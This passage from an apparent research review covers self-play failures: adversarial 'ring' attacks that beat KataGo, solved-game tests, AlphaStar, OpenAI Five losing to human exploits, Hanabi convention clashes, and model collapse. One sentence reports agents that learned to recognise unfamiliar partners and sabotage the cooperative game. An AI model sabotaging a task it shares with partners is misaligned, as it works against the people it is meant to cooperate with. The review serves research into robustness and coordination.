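More search also helps, and against some attacks it is close to a full defence. The gift attack fades above about 1,000 visits, and the separately trained ring attack in the table nearly disappears at 4,096. More search is much less effective against the strongest ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues compared these attacks with an ordinary opponent, a copy of the same engine limited to 512 visits. The engine needed more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, even though the copy was superhuman in most of these tests and ring adversaries play like beginners.

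Another reply is that the attack took some 30 billion queries to KataGo's network. This estimate assumes 100 moves per game, since the original adversary trained on about a million games and used roughly 300 queries to plan each move. A company that runs an engine on its own servers could notice and block that many queries. It could also keep updating the engine so that the attacker never had a fixed target, an option that Tseng and colleagues mention but did not test.

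These measures would make attacks harder to discover but would do little against one already found on a public engine. The people who beat FineArt and Golaxy did not need billions of queries to either engine, because they had learned the idea from games against KataGo.

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger type of network that KataGo began releasing that month.

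### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu has suggested that the problem lies in how the network counts liberties. Information about a group passes from stone to neighbouring stone. In a ring, it can travel all the way round, and the network may be unable to detect when it returns to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

Some experiments fit this idea. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing a single stone, which barely affected the score and left the best moves the same. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. The clearest differences inside the network were in a few channels of its 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. The transformer made the same kind of error. On an 11×11 board, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent in a position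 that Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7 percent, which was about right.

The transformer's failure shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. A much deeper transformer might do better. But if too little depth were the problem, one would expect small boards to be easier, and this transformer failed on boards as small as 11×11. The experiment left part of the design unchanged, since the transformer used KataGo's input features and output layers.

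Limited search explains why KataGo fails to correct the error. The decisive mistake often comes several moves before the capture, and the adversary learned to widen this gap. The gap averaged 6.4 moves against a KataGo with little search and 8.4 against one with 10 million visits. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion. Limited search doesn't explain why the network misjudges these positions so badly to begin with, since a beginner can see that the ring is in trouble without calculating very far.

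That leaves self-play, which Tseng and colleagues call "a likely remaining candidate". Their suspicion is essentially the coverage problem. An engine that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings, which Wu says are very uncommon in normal play.

A Go opening called the Flying Dagger provides a clear example of such a gap. Early versions of KataGo misplayed this notoriously complicated opening, and Wu fixed the problem by adding positions from it to the training games. The transformer was trained without those positions. It fell badly behind in the opening against the professional Ryan Li and lost, then won a second game after Li agreed to avoid the opening.

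More self-play did not fix the ring weakness either. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and stayed vulnerable, as did a small convolutional engine that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. Both engines lost to the original adversary more often as they grew stronger, perhaps because a very weak engine plays too erratically for the adversary to trap it.

But a lack of examples in self-play can't fully explain KataGo's weakness, because the network also generalised poorly from the examples it did get. After nine rounds of training against ring attacks, it had seen a great many rings and still lost to one with a slightly different shape inside.

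That second weakness also appears in systems trained without self-play. Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have labelled, and attackers can make them fail with tiny changes to the picture. Tseng and colleagues accept that the common cause may be deep learning in general. Their experiments cannot settle this, because all the engines they attacked had learned by self-play and they had no other kind for comparison.

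The obvious control is an engine trained on human games, with the same network design and search as a self-play engine. Researchers would train adversaries against both engines with equal budgets. The engines would need to be about equally strong, since vulnerability changed with strength in the transformer experiments. Matching them at a superhuman level would be hard, but the test doesn't require superhuman engines because much weaker ones also have the weakness.

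If the engine trained on human games were just as easy to beat, the weakness could not be specific to self-play. If it were more robust, the reason might still be that human games contain more ring positions. Training a third engine on self-play, with ring positions added until they were as common as in the human games, could test this. Training a fourth against varied opponents would test the narrower idea that the weakness comes from an engine always playing a copy of itself.

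The closest thing to such a control so far is a 2024 study of ResTNet, an engine that combines convolution with a transformer and learned from existing games instead of its own. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a convolutional network but still misjudged some ring positions. This is some evidence against blaming self-play alone. However, the training games came partly from other engines, which had probably learned by self-play and so would have passed on the same gaps.

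## Solved games as an exact test of self-play

Training an adversary to find an engine's mistakes takes a lot of compute, and a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the engine has none. Some games are simple enough that a program can work out perfect play and mark any move as right or wrong. In these games, researchers can test an engine in positions it would never reach in its own games, without first finding an attack.

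### Nim

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play depends on the nim-sum, which is the exclusive-or of the heap sizes written in binary. Each digit of the nim-sum is 1 if an odd number of heaps have a 1 in that place, and 0 otherwise. A player wins by making the nim-sum zero on every turn. The opponent's reply changes one heap, so it always makes the nim-sum nonzero, and some move can then restore it to zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

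Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the eights column, so the winning move has to shrink that heap. Flipping its eights, twos and ones digits turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from it.

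Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the others added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. Even the largest board has only 645,120 possible positions. The value network told won positions from lost ones about 90 percent of the time with five heaps, a little over 60 percent with six, and about 50 percent with seven, which is no better than guessing. The seven-heap network also chose moves about as badly as a random player. Search did not make up for this, since 4 million simulations failed to identify any of the starting position's three winning moves.

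The program's own training records looked better than these results. Its Elo rating against earlier versions of itself rose on all three boards, though on the largest it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. The training losses fell too. The networks were fitting the results of their own games without learning the rule that decides who wins.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An *expert* finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

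A champion can know much less than an expert. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2, because each later move removes exactly one heap and neither player has a real choice. An engine that has memorised this one move is a champion. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of 2 remains with any number of heaps of 1, which requires working out whether that number is odd or even.

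The five-heap engine shows the same gap. From the starting position, its policy network gives 97.9 percent to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. Taking two counters from the heap of 7 instead leads to the position in the table above, where the network gives 97.4 percent to taking eight counters, which loses. The value network correctly rates that move as hopeless, but the search still misses the right move, taking seven counters. The visit shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried it about nine times in 4.2 million simulations. This mistake does not stop the engine from being a champion, because the position never arises when the engine moves first and opens correctly, and a perfect opponent beats it anyway when it moves second.

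A champion has no exploitable weakness from the starting position, however badly it would play from other positions. KataGo doesn't meet even this standard, since adversaries beat it from an empty board.

### Is parity the obstacle?

Each digit of the nim-sum is a *parity*, a record of whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis argue that this is why the networks fail. With one heap hidden, the rest of the board may give no clue about who is winning, whereas half of a chess or Go board usually gives some. A network that learns by improving on partial patterns therefore has little to start from. Self-play makes this worse, because the wrong side often wins when both players are weak, and the positions are then mislabeled. And if the network can't usefully guide the search, the search won't find better moves for the network to learn.

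They ran two controls on five heaps. In one, lookup tables replaced the neural networks, and everything else stayed the same. The tables reached about 80 percent accuracy, and their choice of moves was about twice as accurate as the network's. But they were no better than the network at telling won positions from lost ones, which is the parity problem. In the other control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The program mastered this game within ten rounds. Parity doesn't matter in this game, but the game is also much easier in other ways, because the best move is always to take a single counter.

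In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) ran a cleaner test by changing what the network could see. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved, the player does not need to calculate it again. For example, if the heaps are 3, 5 and 6 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, the exclusive-or of 5 and 4 is 1. The right reply is any move that also changes a heap by an exclusive-or of 1, such as reducing the 3 to 2. That leaves 2, 4 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero. A network that sees both the previous board and the current one only has to find the heap that changed and match the change in another heap.

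Riis trained two small networks of the same design on a million positions with 20 heaps, each labelled with all the winning moves. The network that saw only the current board chose a winning move about 8 percent of the time. The one that also saw the previous board eventually reached 99.998 percent. Partway through training it had stalled at about 54 percent, and nearly all its wrong moves at that point were wrong only in the lowest binary digit.

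This supports the parity explanation, since the extra board removes the need to compute parity over the whole position. The single-board network's failure also weakens the case against self-play. That network had perfect labels and no self-play, so self-play cannot be the only reason that Nim is hard for networks.

However, the remedy works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so the network cannot be relied on to find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. Riis reports one training run and did not test whether self-play would discover the method. Riis proves that one restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity on arbitrarily large boards, but ordinary networks fall outside that class, so the result does not mean that neural networks in general are incapable of parity. Zhou and Riis had used a recurrent network, which reads its input piece by piece, because it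 can compute parity in principle, but it failed to learn to do so.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp and Connect Four and checked their moves with exact solvers. They also trained versions with an extra loss term that rewarded the network for preferring the solver's moves, leaving the search and the self-play procedure unchanged.

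| Game | Training | Solver's move in self-play games | Perfect games | Solver's move in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| | With solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
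| | With solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

The Connect Four figures make play look slightly worse than it is, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. The Chomp figures count only positions where a winning move exists. On both rectangular boards, the program trained by self-play alone turned a winning position into a losing one with its opening move in all 60 games.

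On square boards, the same kind of program played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues published, where it followed a simple winning plan. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the row or column onto the other. This plan kept the program away from nearly all the difficult positions, so it could win without learning to play them well.

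Solver labels did not make the program an expert either. On the 10×11 board it played 60 perfect games, yet it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It played all 60 games against itself, so they don't show whether an unusual reply could have led it into a position it misplays.

Following Riis, Kong and colleagues also gave the Chomp network the three most recent boards, but it did no better than the plain version. They point out that a move in Chomp removes a whole block of squares, so comparing two boards gives no simple rule like the one in Nim. Their network also learned from self-play, while Riis's learned from perfect labels, so the game may not be the only reason the results differ.

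In their self-play games, 14 percent of the Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move ended in a win for that player because the opponent failed to take advantage. AlphaZero's training would mislabel all these positions as wins. Solver labels did not fix this, and the figure for that version was 17 percent.

The poor openings that Kong and colleagues saw probably reflect too little training. Each Chomp network learned from only 7,000 games and each Connect Four network from 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained a Connect Four program on 7.5 million games, and it learned to win from the starting position.

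Even so, the larger program wrongly evaluated many positions outside its usual play. Grupen and colleagues made it play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move it rated lowest. They found 52,768 different endgame positions that its value network evaluated badly, often predicting a loss in a won position or the reverse.

A check of every legal tic-tac-toe position found that the value network was confidently wrong in about 4 percent of them. The program still never went wrong in real games, because search compensated for the network's errors. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited, and the severe ones disappeared when training games started from random legal positions instead. This is direct evidence for the coverage problem, at least in a very small game, because the network could represent the right answers but had not learned them through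 self-play from the normal starting position.

### Chess and Go endgames

Nobody has solved chess, but tablebases give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

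A strong Lc0 network made mistakes in 0.23 percent of 20.6 million four-piece positions when it chose moves without search. With 400 simulations per move, the error rate fell to 0.0035 percent, or 714 positions. A network from very early in training made mistakes in 10 percent of the positions without search and 0.8 percent with it. The strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endings when it used search.

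The remaining errors occurred at higher rates in rare types of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4 percent of the positions tested were draws. Without search, the strong network went wrong in 2 percent of these draws but 0.15 percent of the wins. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by distance from checkmate, the rarer groups also had higher error rates. This fits the coverage explanation, though they did not count how often each type came up in Lc0's training games.

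Endings with more pieces are harder. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested a sample of five-piece positions and found that Lc0 without search spoiled 1.3 percent of wins and 1.1 percent of draws overall. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, both figures were about 3.5 percent. Stockfish's much smaller network did slightly worse overall. A short search greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four-piece endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

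Search can also fail for a very long time. In a composed chess puzzle described in *Chess AI* (2021), Lc0 examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. It devoted 92.5 percent of the search to one wrong move, partly because its network had given that move about twice the probability of the right one.

Go endgames provide an exact test of KataGo that does not involve rings. When the remaining contests on the board are independent, a solver can analyse each one and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) gave a strong KataGo network 22 composed puzzles, each of which White can win by half a point. The network found a winning move in 58 percent without search and 74 percent with 100 visits. As visits increased further, up to 102,400, the results improved at first and then got worse. On one puzzle, KataGo rejected the only winning move even after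 more than 200,000 visits.

They also had KataGo play against the solver from positions in perfect solutions to some of these puzzles. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of them. The puzzles are deliberately difficult and have tiny margins, so these rates are weak evidence of KataGo's accuracy in ordinary games. But they show that a superhuman engine has gaps besides the ring weakness, and that a solver can find them without any training.

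### From wrong moves to lost games

An opponent can exploit a mistake only by reaching a position where the engine makes it. Lc0's 714 four-piece mistakes are probably of little use to an attacker, who would have to steer an entire game into one of those positions. If the mistake throws away a win, the attacker must also have reached a lost position first. By contrast, the Chomp programs trained only by self-play went wrong on the first move in every recorded game on the rectangular boards, so an opponent with the solver would have beaten them every time.

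An accuracy rate does not distinguish these cases. To estimate exploitability, researchers would need to have the solver play full games from the starting position, choosing the most damaging replies. This is practical in Connect Four and small versions of Chomp, but not in full-size Go.

The Nim and Chomp networks were also far smaller than KataGo's and had much less training, so their error rates are a poor predictor of a large engine's. The chess results suggest that more training removes most mistakes, but even after full-scale training, Lc0 and KataGo still fail on some positions that a solver handles easily.

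## Opponents and partners unlike the system itself

A self-trained system can fail even when no one is looking for its mistakes. The copies it trained with used only some of the strategies the game allows, and people may prefer others. In a competitive game, an unfamiliar strategy may beat the system. In a cooperative game, the system can fail even with a skilled and willing partner if the two have learned different ways of working together.

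### AlphaStar's league

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies partly out of each other's sight and try to destroy each other's base. Each type of army beats some types and loses to others, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even training against a mixture of all past versions did not produce strong players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind instead trained its program AlphaStar in a league of varied opponents.

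Every agent in the league started as a network that imitated recorded human games. The *main agents* learned to beat every other agent. They played past members of the league, most often those they found hardest to beat, and sometimes the current main agents. *Main exploiters* played only the current main agents, so they could specialise in a single trick that would fail against other opponents. *League exploiters* played past members of the whole league and looked for weaknesses that many of them shared.

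From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter could then restart from the human-imitating network and look for a new weakness, while the main agents learned to beat its frozen copy. DeepMind ran three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

AlphaStar's final main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the game's official server. They played anonymously, and each played only 30 games in its final form, so nobody could study them and plan against them. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

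They tested the exploiters' contribution in smaller experiments on one map:

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how hard the league is to exploit, and higher is better. This score rose much more than the main agents' ratings did, but it describes the whole league, and a human opponent faces only one main agent.

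Another experiment showed that an agent can have a high rating even when it has forgotten how to beat some of its past versions. Pure self-play reached 1,519 Elo, almost the same as the 1,540 of an even mix of self-play and games against past versions. But the pure self-play agent's win rate against its toughest past version averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the mix. Training only against past versions also prevented forgetting, but led to much lower ratings of 1,273 or less.

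AlphaStar also depended on human data, which supplied strategies that self-play would have struggled to discover. Without that data, its rating in these experiments was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in bot. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

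### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used a copy of the same network for each hero on its team. It played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, with random variations in heroes and equipment. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of the usual 117 heroes.

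OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4 percent). Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games in total. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0 percent.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. The players avoided large fights, attacked buildings along separate routes and used invisibility to escape. They had also bought equipment for quickly destroying OpenAI Five's most important building, which it was slow to defend. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so this plan kept it from playing the kind of game it played best.

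Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that work against hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, but the 7,257 public games gave players far fewer chances to find exploits than the million or so games the original Go adversary trained on. Even so, one team found a plan that worked repeatedly. OpenAI retired the system after the event, so later players could not refine the plan.

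A program can also do some of this searching. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) divided a simulated football pitch into 160 areas and searched for starting positions where a strong football program did much worse than a reference player. The weaknesses the search found included mistakes over the offside rule.

### Taking moves away

A change in the rules can also put a system in an unfamiliar game. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained agents by self-play and then let an attacker remove some of one player's legal actions. In a simplified form of poker, for example, the attacker might stop the player from raising with a particular card after a particular bet. The player trained for 500 hands under these restrictions, then the attacker adjusted them to reduce the player's winnings, and the cycle repeated 20 to 25 times. The opponent kept all its actions and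 continued to learn.

In the version with about 50 decision states, the restricted player lost 2.57 points per hand, 2.2 times as much as when actions were removed at random. With 5,531 states it lost 3.00 points, 4.8 times as much as with random removal. The ratio had already reached 4.6 at 389 states, though Kujur takes the overall increase as a sign that the attack gets stronger in larger games. All of these games are tiny compared with full-scale poker, and no game Kujur tested had more than five actions to choose from.

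It is also unclear how much of the damage reflects brittle training. In the 50-state game, another kind of agent lost 2.65 points per hand when it continued training under the restrictions, compared with 2.71 for one that learned from scratch under the final restrictions. Since a fresh start did not help, much of the loss probably comes from having fewer options than the opponent. Kujur reports that self-play amplifies the attack, but the margins of error in that comparison overlap.

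### When two good conventions clash

Suppose one player sees a red or black card and raises their left or right hand, and a partner then names the colour. Both score 1 if the partner is right and 0 otherwise. They can agree that left means red or that left means black, and either convention gives a perfect score. But a player who uses one convention will always fail with a partner who uses the other.

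Self-play does not favour either convention. If separate training runs settle on one at random, half of all mixed pairs will match, so the average score is 0.5, no better than guessing without a signal. With five colours and five signals, there are 120 perfect conventions, and the average score of a mixed pair falls to 0.2. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports this failure in a miniature version of the card game Hanabi. Across 30 training runs, players learned different conventions, and those whose conventions differed failed when paired.

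Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so it at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who learned a different equilibrium. It may win less against a weak player than a strategy tailored to that player would, but it needs no information about the opponent.

With three players, this guarantee disappears even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If everyone always shows heads, nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium in which all three break even. Always showing tails is another. A player who learned heads in self-play will lose 2 in every round against two players who learned tails. Choosing at random limits the average loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a better result. To break even, the player has to know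 something about the others that isn't in the rules.

### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, and they can use a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards are a given colour or number. Experienced players give these hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card". The maximum score is 25.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

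Their remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent with a partner for whom the game's interchangeable parts have been relabelled. In Hanabi these are the colours. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and φ is a random relabelling, Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the team's score. A convention that gives blue a special meaning now fails in most training games, because one player's blue may be the other's red.

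Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which gives a perfect score in training but matches a separately trained partner only about one time in nine. Other-Play chooses the tenth because it is the only lever a stranger can identify.

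In Hanabi, they also tried an extra training task in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable:

| Training | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents' scores when paired with copies of themselves barely changed, so the failures in the first row cannot be detected from these scores. The prediction task helped slightly more than Other-Play, perhaps because it encouraged agents to rely on facts about the cards instead of private codes.

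Twenty members of a board-game club then played with two bots, averaging 15.75 points with the best Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a high score with similar agents did not mean it could work well with people.

Other-Play also requires researchers to know which parts of a game are interchangeable, and it can't resolve every choice between conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes one agent that mostly used number hints to tell its partner to play a card and another that mostly used colour hints, and relabelling the colours can't turn one of these conventions into the other.

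### Overcooked and Diplomacy

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which players share a cramped kitchen and divide the cooking between them. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with a model that imitated human players. The agents did very well with their own copies, but with the human model they did much worse than agents trained to work with it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

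*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a newer version of Overcooked. In one kitchen, self-play agents averaged 145 with the partner they had trained with and −81 with partners from other training runs. Their highest average with partners from other runs in any of the six kitchens was 40.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to advance. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) tested self-play in a version without messages. The agent learned without human games and reached superhuman strength in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a strategy that was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human data.

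A follow-up in 2022 kept self-play but penalised strategies that strayed too far from human play. Two of the resulting agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Here the agents used human data to learn which of many workable strategies the other players were likely to use. Human data had a different role in StarCraft.

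### Working with people without human data

A system can sometimes learn to work with people without training on human games. OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, yet it could play on a team with humans. OpenAI (2019) was surprised by how well this worked and reported that testers felt supported by their computer teammates. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that some teamwork skills do not depend on arbitrary conventions.

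Strouse and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many self-play agents and saves copies from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to work with all of them, including the clumsy early ones. In Overcooked, this agent scored higher with people than either a self-play agent or one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred working with it.

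The method depends on getting a useful range of partners, which is hard. In Overcooked V2, agents from separate Fictitious Co-Play runs averaged between 1 and 46 points when paired, depending on the kitchen. Training partners to be different can also backfire. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that learned to recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, which made them look different from other agents even when their conventions were much the same.

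*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents not to read hidden meanings into each other's moves. In three-player Hanabi, its simplest version scored 20.52 with its own copies and 20.41 with separately trained agents, compared with 23.98 and 17.36 for Other-Play. With a bot that imitated people, it scored only 13.10, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. Agents trained this way still don't know the conventions that people use.

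Chirra and colleagues recently got much better results by asking language models to write game-playing programs. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it in games against itself and revise it, and was told to make it work with independently written partners. In the Overcooked V2 kitchen where self-play agents had averaged −81 together, programs that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 172. The programs also worked well with those written by other models and in two newly designed kitchens.

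One Hanabi test used a partner bot that follows conventions popular among human players and scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. An earlier self-play method scored 3.96 with this bot. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with it. When the model had read a few pages describing the conventions, its programs scored 20.25, closing most of the gap to 21.05.

These experiments included no live human partners, and the models had learned from human text before they wrote any programs. The models might have known published solutions, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six original kitchens and still outperformed all earlier methods in them. Chirra and colleagues could not determine how much the models' general knowledge helped.

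The instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues instead told the models to maximise their score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves, but the gap between those scores and their scores with separately written partners was wider.

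## Retraining a generative model on its own output

A generative model that retrains on its own output without a judge also learns its earlier mistakes and omissions. This can lead to model collapse, though researchers disagree about which kinds of damage the term covers. Their main worry is that AI-written text is filling the web, where developers get text to train new models.

### How rare content disappears

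Suppose a model has learned exactly how common every topic is, and one topic appears in one document in a million. The model generates a million documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them covers the topic is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the topic in its training data and cannot pass it on.

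A topic that survives the first round can still disappear later, because its count drifts at random. After ten rounds, the chance that this topic has vanished is about 84 percent. The chance is about 18 percent for a topic that starts with an average of ten documents, and negligible for one that starts with a hundred. Retraining therefore reduces the variety of topics, even though the expected share of each stays the same because the few that happen to grow gain what the others lose.

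Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early from late model collapse. In the early stage, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare content. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has very little variety.

In the example above, the process ends when a single topic fills every document. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected number of rounds before this happens grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a model of this kind with trillions of data points could go through trillions of rounds. But rare topics can disappear in the first round.

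Real networks generalise rather than simply count topics, so they may be able to write about something missing from their latest training data. But developers often make models favour likely words when generating text, which removes rare content faster than random sampling does.

### Shrinking variance

The same thing happens to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Fit one to M samples, draw M new samples from the fitted curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean:

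σ̂² = (1/M) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After n generations the expected variance is

(1 − 1/M)^n · σ².

With M = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 generations. At the start, one sample in 370 was at least three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value and the mean has not moved, about one in 1.4 million is now that far from the centre.

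Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. A 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall, for example, leaves 99 percent of the original value. With M = 100, the median run has about 36 percent of its initial variance after 100 generations, compared with about 13 percent when using the biased estimate.

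Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that when the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated, the expected squared error grows without limit, even though the variance approaches zero in almost every run. The average is misleading here because a few runs in which the variance becomes very large raise it.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to *statistical approximation error*, which comes from using finite samples and would disappear with infinite ones. They also describe two secondary causes. *Functional expressivity error* occurs when the model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, such as a poor choice of objective. All three can build up over generations.

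### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token passage and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34.

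Shumailov and colleagues reported a performance loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points when later generations trained only on generated text. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

The text from the first setting deteriorated. Given a passage about the architecture of church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the original would almost never have written, so they were accumulating errors as well as losing variety. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves made them worse, doubling their perplexity.

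The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from finite samples, because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and would discard rare text even if the model were perfect. The experiment also tested fine-tuning of a small model, whereas the worry about model-generated text on the web concerns pretraining.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

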